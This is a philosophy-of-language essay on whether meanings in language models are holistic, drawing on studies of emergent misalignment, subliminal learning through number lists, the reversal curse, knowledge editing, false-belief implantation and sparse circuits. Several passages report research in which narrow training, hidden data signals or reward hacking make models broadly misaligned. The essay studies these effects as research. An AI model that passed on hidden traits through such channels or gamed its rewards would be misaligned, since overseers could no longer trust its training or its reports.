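Nadaf has evidence that prompts and fine-tuning work through the same representations. Before any fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences in the model's activations. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. These results come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The removal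 may therefore have prevented the model from learning that behaviour at all, rather than only from generalising it.

The formula is surely also too simple, since nobody has shown that a model's dispositions divide neatly into characters. But the formula does show that a model's behaviour can change on every subject without any word changing its meaning, unless we define meaning in a way that rules this out.

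### Numbers and cats

Emergent misalignment at least has a recognisable theme, since bad code and bad advice are both bad. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, doesn't. Nief and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators.
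4. They fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than before.

Skills can also be passed on this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student model trained on those answers got better at counting letters. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%.

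Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. *Beyond Owls* confirms this. A student built on a different model from its teacher scored 9.5% at counting letters, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special skill. But some transfer can occur between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

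This is a problem for a holist who counts every dependence in a network as part of meaning. In the Qwen student, training on "412, 533, 654" affects what the model says about cats. If that connection is part of the role of "412", the numeral means something in this family of models that it doesn't mean in most others. A role theorist should deny that it is. Nobody infers anything about cats from 412, and presumably the student doesn't either. The connection is a side effect of the network storing two things in the same weights, just as a headache can make someone gloomy about the economy without being a premise in her reasoning.

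The need for a shared starting model supports this reply. The trait seems to pass to the student mainly through the particular weights, which models from different families don't share. If it passed through the relations among words, a student from another family ought to pick it up nearly as well, because different families arrange their words in similar patterns. In Grindrod, Porter and Hansen's terms, the signal depends more on absolute position, which a relational theory of meaning ignores, than on differential structure.

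The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at an intermediate LoRA adapter size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A change in what the student means by "wolf" ought not to depend on whether the prompt includes a sentence saying who made the model.

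### The same word in two checkpoints

In one way, two checkpoints are easier to compare than two separately trained models. The later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one, and both normally divide text into the same tokens, so an engineer can match their vectors for "dog" without a dictionary or a search for the best match.

But common descent can't be enough for sameness of meaning, because a word's role can gradually drift until it matches the role another word used to have. A role theorist could therefore use descent to propose a pair of words and then check it. The new checkpoint's "dog" should correspond clearly better to the old checkpoint's "dog" than to its "wolf", "pet" or any other word. The check should use inferences wherever possible, not just distances. It should also ask both checkpoints to answer as the same character and after the same instructions. Otherwise a change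 in the default character will look like a change in the whole vocabulary.

By this standard, Stein's "know" keeps its meaning after the addition of Hemingway, and "glass" probably doesn't. "Robbery" very likely keeps its meaning after training on insecure code, because the model still connects it with banks and money. "412" should keep its meaning after the lesson about cats if the student still treats it as an even number smaller than 533, which would be easy to check.

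The standard is enough for a good deal of research, although it doesn't show that two words mean exactly the same thing, and a full holist will say that it only picks out the closest of many slightly different words. Suppose a team has found that models avoid technical words with users they believe to be children. The team can check whether a fine-tuned checkpoint still infers that a child is young, probably goes to school and can't legally sign a contract. If it does, it still makes sense to ask whether the old finding holds for the new checkpoint. If it now applies "child" to anyone who has parents, the team needs another word for what it was studying.

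## Facts learned in one direction and edits that do not spread

Narrow training can change how a model behaves on almost any subject, yet a model that learns a single new fact often fails to infer its most immediate consequences. For example, a model can learn that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film and still be unable to say who directed it.

Holists usually picture a speaker's beliefs as a web in which a change to one belief changes all the others. A person may overlook what follows from her beliefs even if her meanings are interdependent, but role semanticists care about which inferences a model actually draws. Researchers can teach a model one fact and check what else changes. This measures *inferential integration*, the degree to which the model uses what it has learned in relevant inferences.

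### Names and descriptions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people. Some people were always introduced name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. When the questions kept the order used in training, the largest model answered 96.7% correctly for the people introduced description first and 50% for the others. When the questions reversed the order, these scores fell to 0.1% and 0%. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more wordings and extra people described in both orders made no difference.

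They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the 1,573 parent-child pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten tries at each. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked for her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

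When the prompt included the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", GPT-3 models of every size could name the director almost without error. So the models could reverse a sentence in the prompt, but not one they had learned in training.

### Why training works in one direction

For a sentence of the form "*A* is *B*", next-token training reduces

−log P(*B* | "*A* is"),

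which makes *B* more probable after *A*. No term in the calculation contains the probability of *A* given *B*. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step may therefore add information about *B* to the model's representation of *A* without doing the reverse.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. A simplified example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network has a table of scores, with a row for the person in the question and a column for each possible answer. It learns that Alice's husband is Bob, so the score for answering "Bob" to a question about Alice is 1. Let *x* be the score for answering "Alice" to a question about Bob:

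| | Answer "Alice" | Answer "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Question about Bob | *x* | 0 |

Many values of *x* fit the training data. In networks of this kind, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is low when the rows repeat one another. Here the norm is 1 + |*x*|, so training leaves *x* at 0 and the network never learns the reverse.

Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" turns the two zeros in the table into ones. For *x* between 0 and 1, the norm becomes √(4 + (1 − *x*)²), which is smallest when *x* is 1. The network now answers "Alice" when asked about Bob, although the new sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. The proof relies on the idealisation that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. But the method also worked in a real language model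 with a billion weights, raising its success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

A model shouldn't reverse everything it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use the proper inverse of a relation, such as "son" for "mother", rather than just swap two words.

### How much of the failure remains

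The simplest remedy is to supply the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a model infer consequences of the training sentences with those sentences in its prompt, then added the consequences to the training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on reversals about the invented celebrities after ordinary fine-tuning, but nearly perfectly after fine-tuning on the expanded data or with all the training sentences in its prompt.

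They also found an exception that might favor holism. When they taught the model a whole system of categories, with nonsense words in place of words like "eagle" and "bird", ordinary fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals. They suggest that other facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use the second fact to conclude that eagles are birds, at least by association.

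Other methods hide words at random and train the model to fill them in. With this training, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, got 86.4% of reversals right with one model and 45% with another. But accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the names that the reversed questions asked for. The models' vectors for a fact and its reverse were still far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably identify the step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored two separate facts rather than one fact usable in both directions, although the classifier might have missed a more complicated link between the two.

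Reasoning models can partly get round the problem. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory in writing before answering. On some syllogisms whose premises it had learned separately, it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. Pure reversals were harder. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model checked the people it had learned about one at a time. This works because each check runs in the direction the model learned, from name to description. But the model has to think of the right name first, and it often misjudges whether a description fits, so it still did much worse on reversals than with the facts in its prompt.

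For well-known facts, the gap is now small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model think before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

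GPT-5 may have learned many of these Wikipedia facts in both directions, because they appear all over the internet, often in both orders. These results therefore don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have learned in only one direction.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in a trained model without retraining the rest. Well-known methods include ROME, which rewrites part of one layer, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers and many facts. Both treat a table of weights *W* as a memory. When the model reads "Prince", the table receives a vector *k* and produces *Wk*, from which later layers can extract facts about the singer. To replace that output with a new vector *v*\*, an editor can use

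*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*, while a vector at right angles to *k* produces the same output as before. ROME's formula is a little more complicated because it is also designed to preserve the table's other contents, but the example shows why an edit may not spread. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, and the brother's name produces a vector at right angles to *k*, the edit won't change the answers to questions about the brother.

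Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their examples gives Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table lists questions relevant to this edit and gives MEMIT's accuracy on each kind of question in GPT-2, averaged over three sets of edits.

| Question | Right answer after the edit | Accuracy on questions of this kind |
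|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 29% |
| What do Prince's siblings do? | Now includes Nicholas's profession | 35% |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas | 39% |
| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas, since this is Prince's full name | 98% |
| Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson, as before | 73% |
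| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 39% |

Cohen and colleagues included only edits that the model could repeat and questions it could already answer, so these failures aren't due to the model lacking the other facts. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across the editing methods and models they tested. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the editing methods, with GPT-3 averaging between 78% and 90%.

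The question about Prince's mother bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that a network has no separate beliefs to add or remove. The edit should leave the answer unchanged, but the model lost most facts of this kind. When the model failed to infer a new answer that the edit implied, it often didn't give the old one either. In a sample of ROME's failures on GPT-2, the model kept its old answer in only 27% of cases and otherwise declined to answer or produced something unrelated. So the edit did affect other facts, but often not in the way that logic requires.

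Longer chains of inference are harder still. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example that changing Britain's prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J could repeat 96% of the new facts, but its accuracy on questions that needed two to four facts, at least one of them edited, fell from 40.5% to 7%. Having the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy only to 11.8%. Leaving the weights unchanged and letting the model consult a list of the edits at each step raised it to 38.9%.

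Later work has found the same weakness, which *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) calls the reasoning gap. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a reasoning model may give the edited answer as its next word, then return to the old fact as it reasons. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports more success from training a model on questions it can answer only by reasoning with the new facts.

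### Cakes at 450°F

If an edit doesn't spread, we may doubt whether the model believes the new fact at all. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models held false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit (a newer relative of ROME), and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents along with ordinary web pages.

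To check whether the belief had spread, the researchers asked the models for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Models trained on the documents generally gave answers consistent with the false fact, as did models with the persuasive prompt, while AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Only the documents produced beliefs that usually survived a challenge. When the researchers warned the document-trained models that someone had just trained them on something false, or had another model argue against them for four turns, those models mostly kept to the false fact, while models with the prompt often gave it up.

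Some of these inferences may already have been in the documents, because the researchers wrote the documents from long descriptions that included a claim's background and likely implications. But some of the apparent inferences were far removed from the claim. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse-cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

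The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller model's activations to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that a model may represent an implanted claim differently from a true one without disbelieving it.

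Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit. They added documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The resulting models spoke well of reward hacking, but when they learned to do it themselves, they still became broadly misaligned, as if they still associated it with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but have unpredictable effects when they must override old ones.

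### Gaps in meaning, in context or in memory

A role semanticist might conclude that the inferential roles in a language model are patchy, so its words mean less than ours, or mean something different. If part of the meaning of "mother" is the inference from "Mary is Tom's mother" to "Tom is Mary's child", a model that knows the first but can't produce the second seems to lack part of that meaning.

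However, the same model usually does draw the inference when the first sentence is in its prompt. Field defines inferential role by conditional probabilities, and the prompt supplies the condition, so on his definition the reversal failure leaves the role of "mother" largely intact. GPT-4 could not get from the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to something it had learned about Tom Cruise. That might affect what the name means to the model, but it would hardly affect what "mother" means to it.

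We could instead attribute inferential roles to a model together with a context, not to its weights alone. This fits models' success in using facts placed in prompts. *Latent learning* (2025) makes a related comparison with memory in people and animals, suggesting that slowly learned knowledge stays tied to the task that taught it, while memories of particular episodes can be used more flexibly. But on this view a word's role changes from prompt to prompt, and information supplied by a prompt is often easy to dislodge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes models take facts in a prompt more seriously, but even the trained models gave up those beliefs when users kept pushing back.

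These may instead be failures of retrieval, which people also have. Calderon and colleagues compare them to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Someone who can't remember which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club still means Oasis by "Oasis". People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as GPT-3's, where learning a fact in one direction didn't help at all in the other.

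Calderon and colleagues cite multiple-choice tests as evidence for retrieval failure. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in these tests, from which they infer that the models had stored the link in both directions. That doesn't follow, because a model with "Oasis" among its options can use the direction it already knows and check where Oasis first played.

A better test would borrow a method from the psychology of memory. An experimenter could teach a model a set of facts in one direction, then train it on the reversed versions and count how many steps it needs. A second copy of the model would first be trained on the same names and descriptions wrongly paired, then on the same reversed sentences. If the first copy learned faster, its weights must have held something useful that the reversed questions had failed to bring out. If it didn't, the weights probably held nothing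 for those questions to retrieve, and the model could complete the inference only with the facts in its context. To find out whether the roles themselves are patchy, the experimenter should put all the premises in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall them. A model that still can't draw the conclusion has a gap in its inferences.

The evidence suggests different answers for different cases. With invented celebrities, the weights seem to hold only the forward link, and the model can complete the inference by reading the fact or by guessing names and checking them. With familiar facts in recent models, retrieval is probably the main problem. Edited facts come closest to being patchy, because written reasoning corrected few of GPT-J's answers, even though it gave the model a chance to state the new fact before using it. The edit may have made the model produce the new answer without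 giving it the corresponding belief.

None of this requires common words to have changed their meanings. The model seems to contradict itself when it uses an inverse-cube law in one conversation and labels it false in another, but there would be no contradiction if "gravity" meant something different each time.

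## Molecularism, local holism and modules in networks

A language model uses what it learns in some inferences and not in others. Molecularists think that, similarly, the meaning of a word depends on some other meanings but not on all of them. If they are right, two people can mean the same thing by "mother" while disagreeing about gravity, and fine-tuning a model on physics needn't change what it means by "mother". Molecularists have always found it hard to say which connections count. Researchers can look inside a network for boundaries that might settle the question.

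### Learning a language in stages

Dummett's argument for molecularism starts from the fact that people learn a language bit by bit. A child with a few hundred words already understands them, and she uses them to learn others. Dummett concluded that, for each sentence, knowing some limited part of the language is enough to understand it completely. A child has to understand "fragile" to understand "I forgot that it was fragile", but she can understand "fragile" before she can talk about forgetting. He accepted that the words in some groups depend on each other, such as "red", "blue" and "green", or "male" and "female". But he thought that most dependence runs one way, so that a language has rough levels.

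This argument doesn't easily apply to language models. Training adjusts the vectors for common and rare words together, and the model never has to master a small language before it moves on to a larger one. If models mean anything by their words, a system can acquire a language without Dummett's stages. His conclusion could still be true of a trained model, because it concerns which parts of a language could survive without the others, whatever order they were learned in.

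Cozzo, in *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?*, offers a test for this kind of dependence. One word presupposes another if ordinary speakers would say that anyone who doesn't understand the second doesn't understand the first. Someone who thinks you can drink a wall doesn't understand "wall", so she doesn't understand "room" either. But we can decide that someone understands "strawberry" without finding out whether she understands "hairdryer". Some dependence runs only one way. Perhaps "wall" presupposes "people", since people make walls, but a girl who grew up in the desert and never heard of buildings could still understand "people".

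Cozzo counts a language as holistic only if every word presupposes every other, so a single missing or one-way link would refute full holism. This argument is a little hasty, because a holist can reply that ordinary speakers are generous and credit someone with understanding "strawberry" when her meaning is merely close to theirs.

### One family of words

Local holism is the view that words within a cluster depend on one another but not on the rest of the language. One way to make this exact is to put two words in the same cluster if each presupposes the other. Under full holism the whole vocabulary is one cluster, while under atomism each word stands alone, with no links to any other.

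Take some words for relatives. "Mother", "father" and "child" plausibly form a cluster, since nobody grasps one of them without knowing how it relates to the others. "Male" and "female" form another. "Mother" presupposes "female", but a farmer's child might sort animals by sex before she knows anything about parents. "Aunt" presupposes the words for parents, and they don't presuppose it. With arrows for presupposition, this gives

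aunt → {mother, father, child} → {male, female}.

If a word's meaning changes, the change can spread only to words that presuppose it.

| Word whose meaning changes | Other words here that may change with it |
|---|---|
| aunt | none |
| child | mother, father, aunt |
| female | male, mother, father, child, aunt |
| salt | none |

So a speaker can revise what she means by "aunt" without changing what she means by "mother". But suppose someone insists that nobody understands "female" without knowing that mothers are female. That adds an arrow from "female" to "mother", which joins five of the words into a single cluster. A few more arrows, through "blood", "person" and "country", would add much of the language to that cluster. The same could happen to the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics, since "mass" has links to kitchen scales as well as to "force". This is why critics regard molecularism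 as an unstable resting point between atomism and holism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The local holist has to say which arrows represent something a speaker must know to understand a word.

### The demand for a principle

Fodor and Lepore think that only the distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences could mark off the inferences that make up a meaning, and that no such distinction exists. Boghossian points out in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993) that they mean no inference is valid solely because of what its words mean, not just that the distinction is vague. They admit that something else might mark off these inferences. Michael Devitt quotes their suggestions in *Coming to our Senses* (1996), which include an inference's length and whether someone makes it on a Tuesday. Fodor and Lepore add that a serious candidate is "hard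 to imagine".

Devitt holds that a few inferences may constitute a word's meaning, and that nobody has given a good general argument that if some do, all do. Devitt (1997), in *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, distinguishes two questions a critic might ask. The first is why a particular property includes these inferential links and not others. Devitt thinks this needs no answer, just as there is no further reason why being a capitalist consists in some facts about a person and not others. The second is what makes a set of links a *meaning*. He answers that it is a meaning if we need to attribute it to people to explain what they do, or to learn about the world from what they think and say.

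Devitt then argues that very different people share the useful properties. We say that physicists and people who know no physics both believe atoms are small. Few of their inferences about atoms match, so what they have in common can't be most of those inferences. He compares a holist about meaning to a holist about economics, who would need a new description of money for every moment in the history of the world economy and could explain nothing with it.

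That is a strong argument against counting most inferences as part of meaning, but it doesn't support counting any, because an atomist can say that the physicist and the ignoramus share a concept of atoms and nothing else. Devitt also rejects theories that identify meanings with roles. He thinks that inferential links belong to a word's meaning only if they help to determine what it refers to. So a role semanticist can use his reply to Fodor and Lepore but still needs her own account of which links count.

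Devitt accepts a weak form of analyticity. If the link to "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "All bachelors are unmarried" follows from that meaning together with the logical truth that all unmarried people are unmarried. But he denies the two claims Quine attacked, that we can know this without evidence and that no evidence could lead us to give it up. Devitt regards understanding a word as a skill, and a speaker can have the skill without knowing which inferences it consists in.

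Boghossian argues that Fodor and Lepore can't do without analyticity themselves. They believe that words have determinate meanings, so they must accept that there are facts about whether two words mean the same. If two words do, replacing one with the other in a logical truth can produce an analytic truth. This establishes very little about "cow" or "mother", which may have no synonyms of the right kind. Boghossian helps the molecularist more when he points out that an inference doesn't have to be valid to be part of a word's meaning, though a speaker may have to *treat* it as valid. The line that molecularists need may therefore not be the one between analytic and synthetic.

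Cozzo proposes that only inferences which speakers neither justify nor see any need to justify can be part of a meaning. A detective's inference from a bloodstain that Tom was in room 7 doesn't qualify, because he can defend it with molecular biology if someone challenges it. But suppose Tom says he remembers being in room 7, and Ethel accepts that he remembers this but refuses to conclude that he was there. No further evidence would help, and we would suspect that she doesn't understand the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection from Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson, that a person can coherently doubt the particular inferences that molecularists put forward. If she can doubt them and still understand the words, refusing to draw them isn't a sure sign of misunderstanding.

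Georges Rey thinks the hard question for any such proposal is what the line would explain. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, asks how an analytic claim differs from something everyone firmly believes, such as that there have been black dogs. Stipulating a definition doesn't settle this, because even if Newton had defined force as mass times acceleration, physicists would still have judged the equation by how well the whole theory worked. But Rey thinks Quine's arguments refute only the idea that the line is easy to find. *Keeping meaning more in mind* separates two problems, distinguishing meaning from belief and reducing meaning to something else. It calls worries about the second premature, because a science needn't drop a plausible approach just because nobody can yet reduce it. Rey (2015), in *Analytic, A Priori, False-And Maybe Non-Conceptual*,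 looks for the explanation in Noam Chomsky's theory of a mental faculty specialised for language.

If that is the right place to look, psychologists will have to find the line by studying the mechanism, because speakers can't find it by reflection. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* (2020) makes a similar case without relying on Chomsky. Well-tested psychological models of how people sort and reason treat a concept as a small bundle of information. A model of someone's concept of a wheel might include that wheels are round, that they roll, and that they roll because they are round, but not everything else she knows about wheels. The evidence for the model then provides a principled reason to draw the line where the model does. One difficulty is that different tasks can call for different models, so a concept may have several structures. The paper accepts this. It leaves neural networks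 for separate discussion.

### What a module might be

A causal boundary inside a network would be a better candidate than Tuesdays for the mark that Fodor and Lepore found hard to imagine. Several things could count as a module with such a boundary:

- A set of weights whose removal damages one ability. If removing one set ruins a model's answers about relatives but not about colours, and removing another does the reverse, the two abilities are at least partly separate.
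- A circuit, which is a small group of units and connections that can perform a task with the rest of the network out of action.
- An expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the relevant layers contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.
- A cluster of features that are active together, such as those for "mother", "father" and "child".

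The most detailed evidence is for circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They set 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed a unit by freezing its activation at its average over the training data, and kept removing units as long as the circuit still reached a loss of 0.15. That is roughly the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

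The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model did badly on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

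1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the place where the text has to end. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

This looks like a small case of local holism, since one neuron distinguishes the two marks by their contrast and removing it would affect both. But the circuit isn't isolated, since its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

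Abilities are harder to separate in dense models, which are the ones people use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models, where many circuits can share a weight. Features can still be separated to some extent, though. For example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features and hardly affected the ones for naming a capital.

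The 16-fold difference also doesn't show how much the circuits overlap, because it measures only their size. Two tasks could have small circuits that share half their parts, and two large circuits in a dense model could have little in common. To show that a circuit serves only one ability, an experimenter has to remove it and test the model's other abilities too.

### From modules to meanings

Even if researchers found clear modules in a large language model, the modules might not match anything we would call a subject. The tasks that Gao and colleagues chose mostly concern the form of code, such as quotation marks and brackets. In a mixture-of-experts model, training adjusts the router to help predict text, which it could do by sending punctuation to one expert and rare words to another. Features can be active together for equally shallow reasons. "Salt" and "pepper" turn up in the same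 recipes, but someone who had never heard of pepper could understand "salt" very well.

A circuit's boundary also depends on choices the researchers make. Gao and colleagues chose a target loss of 0.15, but they could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding connections. A connection that falls outside the circuit at one target may therefore fall inside it at another. They also chose to disable units by freezing them at their average, and other methods might give different circuits. This is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants to use the boundary to decide what belongs to a meaning than for an engineer who wants to know roughly how a model closes quotations.

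Even when we understand how a circuit works, it can be unclear what its values mean. Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was inside another list. The researchers found a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 connections and described one of its values as the depth of nesting. The circuit computes this value by averaging an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far. The average is 0.1 ten tokens into a simple list with one open bracket, but 0.02 a hundred tokens into a nested list with two, so the long nested list registers as less nested than the short simple one. As this predicts, the model often closed long nested lists wrongly, and dense models of similar ability made the same errors. The complete wiring diagram is compatible with saying either that the value means depth and the model makes mistakes about long lists, or that it means the density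 of brackets and the model makes no mistake.

The task closest to inference concerned variable types. If a program defines a variable called "current" as a set, it can later add an item with ".add", but if "current" is a piece of text, it should add to it with "+=". The model first copies the name "current" to the place that says it is a set. When the name reappears, the model uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. This is rather like the step from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal".

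The definition of Python guarantees that sets have ".add". Programmers also often call a set "seen" when it records the items a program has already processed, but this is only a habit. A model could learn both the rule and the habit and use the same circuit for them. The circuit's boundary would then separate what the model has learned about sets from what it has learned about brackets, but it wouldn't separate the meaning of "set" from common knowledge about sets. Rey's question about the black dogs would therefore arise again within the circuit.

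A local holist can accept this and count every inference inside a module, whether or not it looks like a definition, so she doesn't need the distinction between analytic and synthetic. She may also get the right answer about brown cows. If colour words and animal words had separate modules, the step from "cow" to "animal" would stay within one module, while the step from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would draw on both and so wouldn't belong to either. But meanings would still be somewhat unstable. If a model started or stopped inferring that mothers worry too much, its meaning for "mother" would change, and probably those for "father" and "child" too, but not the one for "salt". That is much less alarming than full holism, but it won't satisfy people who think they can change their minds about mothers without changing the meaning of the word.

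### A result that would support local holism

An experimenter could list clusters of words in advance, such as words for relatives and colours, along with the one-way links she expects. She could then retrain a copy of a model so that "child" also covers godchildren, supply all the premises in the prompt, and count how many inferences involving other words change. She would have to compare words that are equally common and have the same grammatical role. The table gives two invented outcomes.

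| Word | Inferences that change, if there is a gap | Inferences that change, if there is a slope |
|---|---|---|
| mother | 30% | 30% |
| father | 28% | 22% |
| aunt | 25% | 15% |
| female | 2% | 9% |
| blue | 1% | 5% |
| salt | 1% | 2% |

With the gap, any threshold from 3% to 24% picks out the same three words. With the slope, a threshold of 20% picks out two words, 10% picks out three and 4% picks out five, so the cluster depends on which threshold the experimenter chooses. Local holism predicts the gap. It also predicts that retraining "female" will affect "mother", though retraining "child" hardly affects "female".

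To connect the cluster with a module, she should find the weights or features that matter for half of the inferences about relatives, disable them, and check that the other half fail too while inferences about colours still work. The result would be most convincing if different methods of finding the module agreed, and if separately trained models had the same clusters. A full holist or an atomist could still disagree, but someone who already accepts role semantics would have a reason to draw the line at the gap that doesn't depend on analyticity.

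Nobody can yet run the whole experiment on a network as easy to interpret as the ones that close quotation marks. Gao and colleagues report that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and they trained their models on Python code, which rarely uses kinship terms. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. If that method scales, researchers could look for the kinship cluster in the sparse model and then test it in the dense one.
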